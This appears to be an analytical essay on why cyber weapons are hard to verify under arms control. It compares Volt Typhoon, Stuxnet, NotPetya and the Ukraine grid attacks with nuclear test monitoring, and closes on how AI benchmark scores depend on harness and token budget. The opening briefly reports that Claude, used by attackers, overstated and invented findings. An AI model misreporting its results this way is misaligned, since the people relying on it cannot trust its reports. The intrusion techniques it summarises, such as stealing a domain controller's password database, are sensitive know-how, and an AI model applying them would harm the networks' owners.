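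The criticism casts more doubt on the report's measurements than on whether the campaign took place. Anthropic could directly see how the attackers used its model, and its account includes unflattering details. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The campaign therefore still needed people who could check the results and recognise false ones.

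American military planners do not seem to expect a smaller workforce. Rudd told the Senate that Cyber Command had a growing number of AI pilot projects, many already affecting operations, but he gave no figure for the work they had taken over from people. He also said the command looked forward to hiring more experts in 2026. Rudd was seeking money from Congress and so had reasons to stress both successes and shortages, but his hiring plans at least show that AI had not removed the need for skilled staff.

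A ceiling on staff would limit operations less if AI replaced even part of each operator's work. If people's share of the labour fell to between 10 and 20 per cent, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. Anthropic's estimate does not establish such a gain, because it measures a share of tactical tasks, not working hours, and checking false results takes time. But inspectors counting staff would miss a gain of any size, because a unit of 50 people has the same headcount with or without AI agents.

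## Access placed in networks in advance

A state with only operators and exploits could not cut a rival's electricity on the day a war began, because the operators would still need time to get through the electricity company's network. If they waited for the crisis, the company might already have patched the flaw they meant to use or switched off its remote access. States therefore have good reason to break in early and keep their access.

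The best public evidence concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese government. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom described its methods in a joint advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The advisory describes an intrusion into an American water utility, in which the group moved through four of the utility's servers over nine months. One server was next to the control systems and held saved connection settings, including some for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

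The group may have been in no hurry, so such an intrusion may take less than nine months. But an attacker who started on the day a crisis began would probably be too late to influence its first weeks.

### Access without a malicious file

According to the advisory, a typical Volt Typhoon intrusion ran as follows:

1. The group studied the organisation, its network and its technical staff.
2. It broke in through a router, firewall or remote-access device, using a known vulnerability or a zero-day.
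3. It obtained an administrator's password, sometimes from the same device.
4. It logged in to the domain controller, the server that manages a Windows network's user accounts.
5. It copied the database of account names and scrambled passwords. Windows locks this file while the server is running, so the group used Windows' own backup function to make a copy that it could open.
6. It probably worked out the passwords on its own computers, where the victim could not see the attempts.

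After that, the group could log in like an employee. It returned from time to time to steal the database again, which kept its passwords current. At one organisation it probably copied the database from three domain controllers over four years.

Specialists call the use of a system's own tools "living off the land". The intruders type commands into programs that administrators use every day, so antivirus software may find nothing to flag. In some cases Volt Typhoon may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, because a login then could have set off an alarm. The group also deleted selected log entries. CISA warns that these intrusions generally lack the usual signs, such as known malicious files.

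This kind of access consists mainly of working passwords and an entry point that the victim's staff also use. An inspector searching the attackers' offices might find a list of passwords but no weapon, and an inspector at the water utility might find only Microsoft's software.

Volt Typhoon did sometimes use malicious software. The advisory mentions a password-stealing tool, a disguised program for relaying traffic, and malware on hijacked home routers. Inspectors would sometimes find such files, but their absence would not show that a network was clean.

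### Why the agencies suspected sabotage

The American agencies confirmed intrusions at multiple organisations, mainly in the communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater sectors. The victims were in the United States and its territories, including Guam. The agencies saw signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

They concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt physical equipment. Their reasons were:

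- **The victims.** Some were small organisations that provided critical services to larger ones or to important locations. The agencies did not think the choice of targets fitted ordinary espionage.
- **The group's inactivity.** After stealing passwords it did little except explore the network and renew its access.
- **The direction of movement.** The group tried manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment. In one case it reached a control system and was in a position to move to a second.
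- **The stolen documents.** In one case it took diagrams and documentation for control systems, relays and switchgear.

Together, these make a strong case for an intention to attack, because a water utility has few secrets that would justify years of effort. None of them proves it alone, since a spy may also wait quietly for years, and a military planner may want diagrams of a power system without planning to attack it through a computer. The evidence comes from the agencies' own work with victims they did not name, so outsiders cannot check most of it. The advisory describes preparation but no disruption.

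In August 2024 China's embassy in Washington denied that Volt Typhoon had a state sponsor and called it a gang of cybercriminals, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Exploited Bug to Compromise Internet Companies, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2024). This claim is hard to reconcile with the group's behaviour, since criminals who got into a water utility would normally try to make money from it.

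### Volt Typhoon since 2024

The FBI disrupted the KV Botnet, one of Volt Typhoon's networks of hijacked routers, in December 2023. The group was already building a replacement. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecommunications company Lumen, described the new network in October 2026 and named it Silent Train.

Silent Train is a method of building temporary relay chains. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) explains that a session starts at a rented server outside the United States, passes through hijacked devices abroad, and leaves through at least one device in the United States, so the traffic looks American to the victim. In the early chains, the operators used home and office devices for a single session and then restored them to their original state.

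In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), a Lumen researcher said that Volt Typhoon could build a new chain of relays in less than two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. He described the number of relays at any one moment as "effectively close to zero". New START gave a missile base one hour to stop movements, and Volt Typhoon could have built 30 chains one after another in that time.

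The researchers notified hundreds of victims over three years, including government bodies, defence contractors, universities and operators of water, energy and transport systems. Hawaii, California and Texas had the most victims. These states have major military installations and support American operations in the Indo-Pacific, so the pattern fits the agencies' conclusion, but it would also fit espionage against the armed forces.

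Other reports suggest that the group has kept trying to reach control systems. The industrial security company Dragos tracks a group it calls Voltzite, which it considers "highly correlated" with Volt Typhoon. Dragos's chief executive says in a press report reposted by SoylentNews that Voltzite broke into American electricity, oil and gas companies in 2025 and got "inside the control loop". This would go further than most intrusions in the 2024 advisory, which the agencies saw mainly in office networks. However, Dragos sells protection against such attacks, and the press report names none of the companies. Citing unnamed sources, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the campaign has also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

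The newer findings describe more malware than the advisory did. Dragos says Voltzite embedded malware in utilities, and Lumen's researchers found small remote-control programs that existed only in the memory of victims' machines. Cisco's researchers found a custom program called KeyDrift in intrusions by a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train. Living off the land is therefore one way to keep access, and the same attackers may use others when a target requires them.

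### American code in Russia's power grid

Like China, the United States reportedly prepares in this way. *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid* (Sanger and Perlroth, New York Times, 15 June 2019) reported that the United States had placed computer code inside Russia's grid and other targets. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the code was a warning to President Putin. Supporters of the operation called it overdue, since American agencies had warned for years that Russia had put similar code in American power plants, pipelines and water systems.

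According to Bloomberg News' *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says*, the United States had probed the Russian grid since at least 2012, and The New York Times found no evidence that it had ever cut the power. Nobody published the code or named a Russian company that had it. The evidence on Volt Typhoon, by contrast, includes technical details from victims' networks. In *US & Russia mutually targeting their power grids* (2019), CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, discussed the danger of retaliation only on the assumption that the report was true.

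Two officials also said they believed President Trump had not been briefed in any detail about the code, as Sullivan (2019) recounted for CNN. If they were right, a declaration of American access based on what the president knew would have been wrong even if he had been honest.

China makes a similar accusation against the United States. In August 2026 its foreign ministry, responding to American claims about a different hacking group, said the NSA had broken into China's National Time Service Center to prepare for future sabotage. *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, also quotes the ministry's complaint that Washington has never responded to such cases.

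### One foothold, three purposes

Ben Buchanan, an American scholar of cybersecurity, explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) why such discoveries are alarming. A state may break into a foreign network to prepare an attack, to steal secrets, or to learn how a rival's hackers work so that it can protect its own networks. The first steps are much the same in each case, and the intruder can change its purpose later without breaking in again. A government that finds the intrusion therefore cannot be sure of its purpose and has reason to fear the worst. If the government responds by breaking into the rival's networks, even just to find out more, the rival faces the same uncertainty.

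The Russian case seems to illustrate the change of purpose. The Internet Governance Project summarises the newspaper's account as an expansion of earlier surveillance into a threat to Russian infrastructure. Volt Typhoon, which is best known for preparing sabotage, may also have been spying. Black Lotus Labs attributed a 2024 campaign to the group with "moderate confidence", and a Lumen researcher thought the attackers had broken into internet companies to watch their customers.

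The advisory on Volt Typhoon is partly evidence against Buchanan's argument, because the agencies believed they could infer the purpose of the intrusions from the targets and the group's behaviour. But they reached that conclusion after studying several victims over a long period. The owner of a single network who saw one unexplained login would have much less evidence.

A treaty that limited "access for attack" would leave each state to classify its own footholds, and a state could describe all of its footholds as espionage. A limit on every foothold would avoid this problem, but it would also limit espionage, including the spying that governments might use to check whether the other side was complying.

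### Why states cannot declare their access

A state gave up little by declaring a missile's location under New START, because the other side could not remove the missile just by knowing where it was. A foothold is inside the rival's own network, so declaring it would let the rival remove it.

If a state declares that it has access to a particular electricity company, the company can disconnect from the internet, change every password and replace or reconfigure its remote-access devices, as CISA advises victims to do. The state will then probably lose its access, even if inspectors never examine a tool.

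It may lose other footholds too. Once the company knows an intruder has been inside, it can search years of logs for the intruder's methods and warn other companies about them. Lumen's researchers worked in much the same way, following individual traces until they had a pattern they could recognise elsewhere, as their lead researcher explains in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026).

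The declaration would also be an official admission that the state had broken into another country's infrastructure. The victim could use it to justify sanctions, criminal charges or retaliation. Governments avoid such admissions even when they seem to want their rivals to know about the access. Bershidsky (2019) noted in *Russia's Power Grid Is an Easy Target for U.S. Hacking* that American officials appeared to have helped publicise the operation in Russia, but did so anonymously.

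Exposure does not always end a campaign. Volt Typhoon kept operating after the 2024 advisory and after the FBI disrupted its botnet. But those measures revealed its methods and relays without giving defenders a list of every network it could enter, which a full declaration would provide.

### Declaring categories of target

A state could instead declare how many footholds it has in each sector, or promise to have none in certain sectors, without naming any network. The 2019 report shows that officials can reveal a category of target while keeping the networks secret, although nobody outside the two governments knows how much of the access survived.

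The smaller the category, the more such a declaration reveals. Suppose a state declares 12 footholds among a rival's 2,000 electricity companies. If the rival thoroughly searched 200 of the companies, chosen at random, it would have about a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one foothold, but on average it would find only 1.2 of the 12. If the state declared five footholds among ten large ports, half the ports would be affected and the rival could search them all. If the category included only the national time service, the declaration would identify the target.

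The sectors may not be secret. The United States already tells its energy and water companies to look for Volt Typhoon, so it would learn little about where to search from a Chinese declaration that named those sectors.

| Declaration | What it reveals | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a named company | The foothold itself | Whether there is a foothold there, which it would then remove |
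| 12 footholds in electricity companies | The sector and the number | Whether there are more than 12, if it finds a thirteenth |
| No footholds in water utilities | Almost nothing | Whether the promise is false, if it finds one |

A promise of zero footholds is the most practical of these because one confirmed foothold would break it. Inspectors would also be searching their own country's networks, so they would not need to enter the other side's offices. Internet carriers and security companies could help, as Lumen did by watching traffic on its own network.

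Their searches could prove a violation but not compliance. Lumen's researchers warn that their observations do not cover all of Volt Typhoon's activity. McDonnell (2026) reports in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that in March 2026 a senior American energy official could say only that hackers were likely already waiting in infrastructure networks. A government that does not know how many footholds are on its own territory cannot check the number a rival declares.

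Finding a foothold would also lead to a dispute over who placed it. The traffic may come from a hijacked router in the victim's own country, and the accused state can blame criminals, as China did.

A ban on breaking into certain kinds of organisation, such as water utilities, would cause disputes over what it covered. Volt Typhoon has attacked companies that manage other organisations' computers. If one such company served 30 water utilities, an attacker with access to it might be able to reach all 30 and still truthfully say it had never broken into a water utility. The ban would have to cover suppliers too, but an attacker who entered a supplier to reach a bank might not know that the supplier also served a water utility.

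## Cyber tests and effects compared with nuclear ones

A state that knew every exploit and foothold its rival had would still need a way to compare them with its own. Nuclear weapons can be compared by yield, which other countries can estimate without the owner's help because instruments thousands of kilometres away can record the seismic waves from an underground test.

### How seismologists measure a nuclear test

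The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The organisation that will verify compliance already runs a worldwide network of sensors. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Baker knows of no major failure by this network.

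Seismic stations do most of the monitoring for underground nuclear tests. Other stations detect sound in the ocean and the air or sample the air for radioactive material. A 1988 report by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment explains how analysts separate tests from earthquakes. More than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep, or in too implausible a place, to be nuclear tests. For the rest, analysts compared the types of seismic wave, which differ because an explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction at once, while an earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other. A station in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of only 0.25 kilotons from 3,800 km away.

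Analysts then convert the strength of the waves into a yield. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give this relation for hard rock at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For a test of 150 kilotons, the logarithm is 2.18. Multiplying it by 0.75 gives 1.63, and adding 4.45 gives a magnitude of 6.08. The relation for Nevada is 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield), which gives a lower magnitude for the same test because hot rock deep under the site weakens the waves. The last column below shows the result of applying the Nevada relation to a test in Kazakhstan.

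| True yield | Magnitude in Kazakhstan | Magnitude in Nevada | Kazakhstan test read with the Nevada relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.92 | 4.5 kilotons |
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 4.73 | 38 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 5.68 | About 470 kilotons |

This mistake had political consequences. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit in 1976. The Americans already had reason to doubt such readings, because they had used the Nevada relation to estimate the yield of their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska and got 300 kilotons. In 1977 a scientific panel accepted that the figures needed correcting for geology, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested.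 From 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) also attributed the claims of cheating to a failure to allow for geology.

Some random error remains even after the right correction. In the 1970s American analysts put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. An error of 0.23 in the magnitude doubles the estimated yield. Combining three independent kinds of seismic measurement reduces the factor to about 1.5. In 1988 both countries compared their methods at a test in Nevada. American sensors in the ground nearby measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the yield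 the Americans had planned.

Very small nuclear explosions are harder to monitor. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior American arms control official, said China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km away, at China's test site. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports his claim that China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber.

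If the Kazakhstan relation held for such a weak event, the magnitude would correspond to about five tonnes of TNT in solid rock. According to OTA, muffling can weaken the low-frequency waves by a factor of up to 70, so a muffled explosion of about 1.6 kilotons could produce the same magnitude. Both figures are rough, because seismologists derived the relation from much larger explosions.

The alleged Chinese nuclear test may not have been an explosion. Ben Dando, who heads seismology at the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the seismic waves were consistent with an explosion but too weak to rule out a natural event, and that only one station had recorded them. The CTBTO found two very small events 12 seconds apart and could not determine their cause. China denies conducting a test.

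Governments are still trying to improve detection at this level. The United States set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026 for this purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). In *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, Peacock (2026) derives a new relation that allows for errors in both the magnitudes and the announced yields.

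Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that nuclear verification methods all rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently. In the dispute over the Chinese event, for example, Washington and the monitoring organisation disagree about what caused a signal, but they are examining the same recording.

### Cyber tests without a signal

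A developer can test a cyber weapon on a replica of the target in a closed network. The test produces no traffic for outsiders to record and, unlike training a large AI model, uses little electricity. Two well-known tests involved heavy machinery, yet outsiders learned of both from people and documents.

In the Aurora test at the Idaho National Laboratory, researchers investigated whether commands sent through a computer could physically destroy a diesel generator. Peterson (2014) quotes an internal US Department of Homeland Security report that dates the test to 4 March 2007. A generator connected to a power grid has to turn in step with the grid. The researchers opened the circuit breaker, which let the generator drift out of step, and then closed it, so that the grid wrenched the generator back. They repeated this until the machine shook, smoked and stopped.

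Information about the test came out in stages:

- **June 2007.** A nuclear industry association called the chief nuclear officers of American power stations to a meeting with mandatory attendance. The memo is in a set of Aurora documents that the US nuclear regulator released years later, NRC's *Web Package for FOIA/PA-2013-0102* (2013).
- **September 2007.** CNN obtained a previously classified video of the test, which the laboratory had made for senior policymakers, as SecurityInfoWatch notes. Homeland Security then acknowledged that the experiment had involved hacking into a replica of a power plant's control system.
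- **July 2014.** Somebody had asked Homeland Security for records about a different "Aurora", a hacking campaign against Google and other companies. SecurityWeek's *DHS Releases Trove of Documents Related to Wrong “Aurora”* reports that the department sent more than 800 pages about the generator test by mistake.

A foreign government watching Idaho by satellite might have seen some smoke, but it could not have distinguished the test from an ordinary engine failure. The video and the official acknowledgement leave little doubt that the test happened, but they are weaker evidence that the attack would work on other generators. Unnamed sources told CNN that it would work on the huge generators that supply most electricity, though the researchers had destroyed only one diesel generator.

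Stuxnet's rehearsal became public only after the worm had been spreading for at least a year. Broad, Markoff and Sanger (2011), in *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay*, reported that Israel had tested the worm over the previous two years at Dimona, the centre of its secret nuclear programme. Reuters' *Israel tested worm linked to Iran atom woes* repeats the claim, made by unnamed intelligence and military experts, that the centrifuges there were "virtually identical" to those at Natanz. Neither government has confirmed this. It is plausible, because the developers needed to know how the machines would respond to unusual speeds, but outsiders have no measurements to check it against.

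### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet needed careful preparation because its payload acted only on particular equipment. Symantec's engineers analyzed the code in 2010 and found that one part of it looked for a certain model of Siemens industrial controller running at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of electric motors. The converters had to come from one of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and operate between 807 and 1,210 hertz. If these conditions held, the code briefly raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz and on other occasions dropped it to 2 hertz.

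The worm also hid its activity. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* describes a component that recorded normal readings at the plant and played them back to the operators during the attack.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, according to an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. The estimate relies on reports by international nuclear inspectors, who could count machines but not determine why each had failed. Iranian centrifuges of that type often broke down anyway, so Stuxnet may have destroyed fewer than 1,000. Its code attacked only if it found at least 33 frequency converters of the makes it targeted, so it would have destroyed nothing at a factory with fewer.

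NotPetya was much less selective. On 27 June 2017 its operators, whom the United States and the United Kingdom identify as Russian military hackers, distributed it through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies use to file taxes in Ukraine. Inside a company, it copied itself between Windows computers using stolen passwords and the leaked EternalBlue exploit, then scrambled their disks. It displayed a ransom demand like ordinary criminal software, but paying could not restore the data.

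Many international companies had offices or suppliers in Ukraine, and the code spread abroad through their internal networks. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The American drug maker Merck, the French building materials company Saint-Gobain and the delivery company FedEx each reported losses of hundreds of millions of dollars.

The total damage from NotPetya is usually put at $10 billion, a figure from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg. The losses commonly given for Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain and Maersk add up to about $2 billion, so most of the total depends on estimates for other victims. The total could be wrong by billions of dollars without changing the comparison with Stuxnet, which, as far as anyone knows, damaged only the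 plant its developers targeted. NotPetya's developers targeted one country, but it damaged companies in dozens of countries.

### Four attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Stuxnet and NotPetya were different programs with different aims. The attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply are a better test of how much an attack's outcome depends on circumstances, because investigators attribute them all to the same unit of Russian military intelligence, which security companies call Sandworm.

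| Date | What happened to the power supply | Main reasons for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours | The attackers controlled breakers at three companies, but crews could close them by hand |
| 17 December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power for a little over an hour | Engineers restored it by hand, and part of the attack failed |
| 8 April 2022 | No confirmed outage | Defenders found the code before it was due to run |
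| 10 October 2022 | An outage of unpublished size | The attackers opened breakers through the grid's own control software |

The attackers who cut power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 had spent months inside the power companies' networks. On the day of the attack, they took over operators' computers and opened the breakers while the staff watched. They also damaged devices that relayed commands to the substations and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. The companies restored power by sending crews to the substations, where the equipment still had manual controls. A more automated grid with fewer field staff might have taken much longer to recover from the same intrusion.

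A year later the group used a program called Industroyer, which sent commands to the breakers automatically. It hit one high-voltage substation near Kyiv and cut off power equal to about a fifth of the city's night-time consumption. Dragos later concluded that the attackers had wanted to do lasting physical damage. They had tried to disable the relays that protect the equipment, so that it could burn out when engineers reconnected the power. But a programming error sent the commands for the relays to the wrong addresses. If the developers had caught the error, the attack might have put equipment out of use for months.

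The April 2022 attack used a new version of Industroyer against a regional electricity company in Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency team worked with ESET to stop it. An early government notice mentioned nine substations temporarily switched off, but a Ukrainian official called that a mistake. Another official said that about two million people would have lost power if the attack had succeeded, but nobody can check that estimate, which comes from the side that defeated the attack.

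The security company Mandiant found that in October 2022 the attackers opened breakers without Industroyer, by gaining access to an outdated control system and using its own command language. Russia was firing missiles at Ukrainian power stations and other infrastructure on the same day. Mandiant did not publish the location or the number of customers who lost power, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the commands from that of the missiles.

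Nobody has published how much work each operation took, and the amounts probably differed. But the available evidence does not suggest that more effort or more sophisticated code produced greater effects. Industroyer, the group's purpose-built program, cut power for a shorter time in 2016 than the attackers had by hand in 2015. Its successor apparently caused no outage. An inspector with both versions of Industroyer could have learned which commands they sent, but not that a defender would stop one of the attacks in time.

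### Severity scores, machine counts and damage costs

Negotiators who wanted a cyber equivalent of nuclear yield could start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which already helps companies' security teams decide which vulnerabilities to examine first. It rates each vulnerability from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and whether the attacker first needs a password.

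Severity scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System work badly as a measure of weapons. The vulnerability behind EternalBlue has the same score whether the attacker installs the destructive NotPetya malware or a program that quietly copies a few files. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine, the attackers opened breakers with the operators' own controls, so that step involved no vulnerability to score. Scores also depend on the version of the system. Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from servers' memory, scores 5.0 in version 2 and 7.5 in version 3. The scores can't be added up either, because two vulnerabilities rated 5 are not equivalent to one rated 10.

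Another possible measure is the number of machines a weapon could reach, which has some value for self-spreading code such as NotPetya. But it would rank Stuxnet, which infected more than 100,000 computers, far above the 2015 attack on Ukraine, in which the attackers cut off power to 225,000 customers by taking control of a small number of operators' computers.

The number of reachable machines also changes even when the weapon's owner does nothing. If a million computers have a flaw on Monday and 600,000 install the patch by Friday, the count falls to 400,000. Inspectors could not get the right total on either day by scanning the internet, because an attacker may be able to reach machines behind a firewall through a supplier or an infected memory stick.

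The cost of damage comes closest to what governments care about, but they learn it only after an attack, and a treaty would have to limit weapons before anyone used them. Even after an attack, figures for a single victim can differ widely. News reports usually put Merck's loss from NotPetya at about $870 million, while Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

The cost of a cyberattack also depends on luck and on how the victim recovers. NotPetya destroyed nearly all of Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that held its user accounts. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the malware arrived, and Maersk used its data to rebuild the network. Without the power cut, the attack would probably have cost Maersk more.

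Measuring a cyberattack's damage in money can also leave out the harm that matters most. According to Ukrainian officials, the 2015 attack on the country's power grid left about 73 megawatt-hours of electricity undelivered. At $100 per megawatt-hour, that electricity was worth only $7,300, but the attack alarmed other countries. An economist could add the cost of cold homes and closed shops, but would have to decide what an hour without power in December is worth, and two governments would have good reason to choose different values.

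Negotiators could combine all three measures in an index, but they would also have to agree on weights, and the index would still depend mostly on information from the target.

### Yield and the target

Nuclear damage also depends on the target. The Nagasaki bomb had a yield of about 21 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb, but it killed fewer people. It exploded well away from its aiming point, and hills shielded part of the city.

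A nuclear bomb releases about the same energy wherever it explodes, although the number of deaths depends on the location. A test in one place therefore gives information about the weapon's power elsewhere. Some warheads let their owner select a lower yield, but they have a maximum that a treaty could limit. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of yield, so a 150-kiloton weapon produces that pressure about 2.15 times as far away as a 15-kiloton one. Planners still need to know the terrain and the population, but they already know the yield.

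The errors in estimating Soviet yields don't weaken this point. A 150-kiloton explosion produced different seismic magnitudes in Nevada and Kazakhstan but released the same energy in both, so seismologists could correct their estimates. With Stuxnet, the damage itself differed, because the worm destroyed equipment at Natanz but not elsewhere.

As a substitute, states might each run their code against a standard test network, much as evaluators score AI models on cyber ranges, and compare how much of the network stopped working. This would be most informative for code that wipes almost any Windows computer. Stuxnet would score zero unless the network included the right controllers and converters, and even then the score would measure what the worm could do to a plant built that way, not to a water utility or a bank. Each state would also have to reveal its code's behaviour to the other side,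 and could disable the code's most destructive functions for the test.

The 1974 treaty could set a 150-kiloton limit without naming a city, a type of building or a state of readiness. A limit on a cyber weapon's effect would have to specify the target's equipment, its patches, its backups and how quickly its staff could switch to manual control, and the target's owner could change any of these the next day.

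## How far an AI model's measured ability depends on the test

In 2026 evaluators got very different scores from the same AI model weights by changing the conditions of the test. This limits how well a test score can serve as the common measure that cyber weapons lack. Evaluators can score a model without attacking anybody, so a government or company could run an agreed test, declare the result and let others repeat the test on the same weights. But even an accurate score can give a poor idea of what the model can do.

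### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and people can solve all the games. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried out GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's results in two harnesses:

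- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve a game, but the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

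A separate setting, the reasoning effort, controls how much the model works on a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 percentage points. The runs in the Standard harness cost more, so lower spending does not explain its lower scores.

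OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled the company. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the increase to settings that retain the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. In one of the games, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

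ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with its developer's own features. For a treaty about dangerous abilities, the higher score would usually matter more, since an attacker can choose the better harness.

If a treaty required states to declare every model that scored above 80 per cent on a test like this one, a state could truthfully report 62.7 per cent and leave Astra off its list. A company selling the model has the opposite incentive, to report the higher score. OpenAI gave the 99.9 per cent figure at the launch and described the test as saturated, meaning the model had reached the top of the scale. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, people then widely compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which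 came from the Standard harness.

### Computing budget and repeated answers

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and each one takes computing power to process.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of raising this limit. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In the main experiment, they gave six models the same simple harness and ran each task several times, with far more tokens than published tests usually allow. The table gives the average gain from the extra tokens.

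| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
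| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The figure for FrontierMath is rough, because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied greatly between models. Still, the table shows that no single correction would work for every test, since medical scores hardly changed with hundreds of times as many tokens.

A larger token budget also helps models on hacking exercises. McFadyen and colleagues analysed AISI's results on 71 of these exercises and found that all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. In an earlier study with the company Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

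AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. The success rate rises by about five percentage points each time the token budget doubles, so it would reach about 35 per cent at 100 million tokens if the trend continued. A treaty that limited success rates to 20 per cent would permit or forbid the same model depending on the token budget used in the test. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

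A larger budget also lengthens a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' horizon on cyber tasks from roughly two hours to 14, at an 80 per cent chance of success. AISI therefore wants evaluators to report a curve of performance against computing budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

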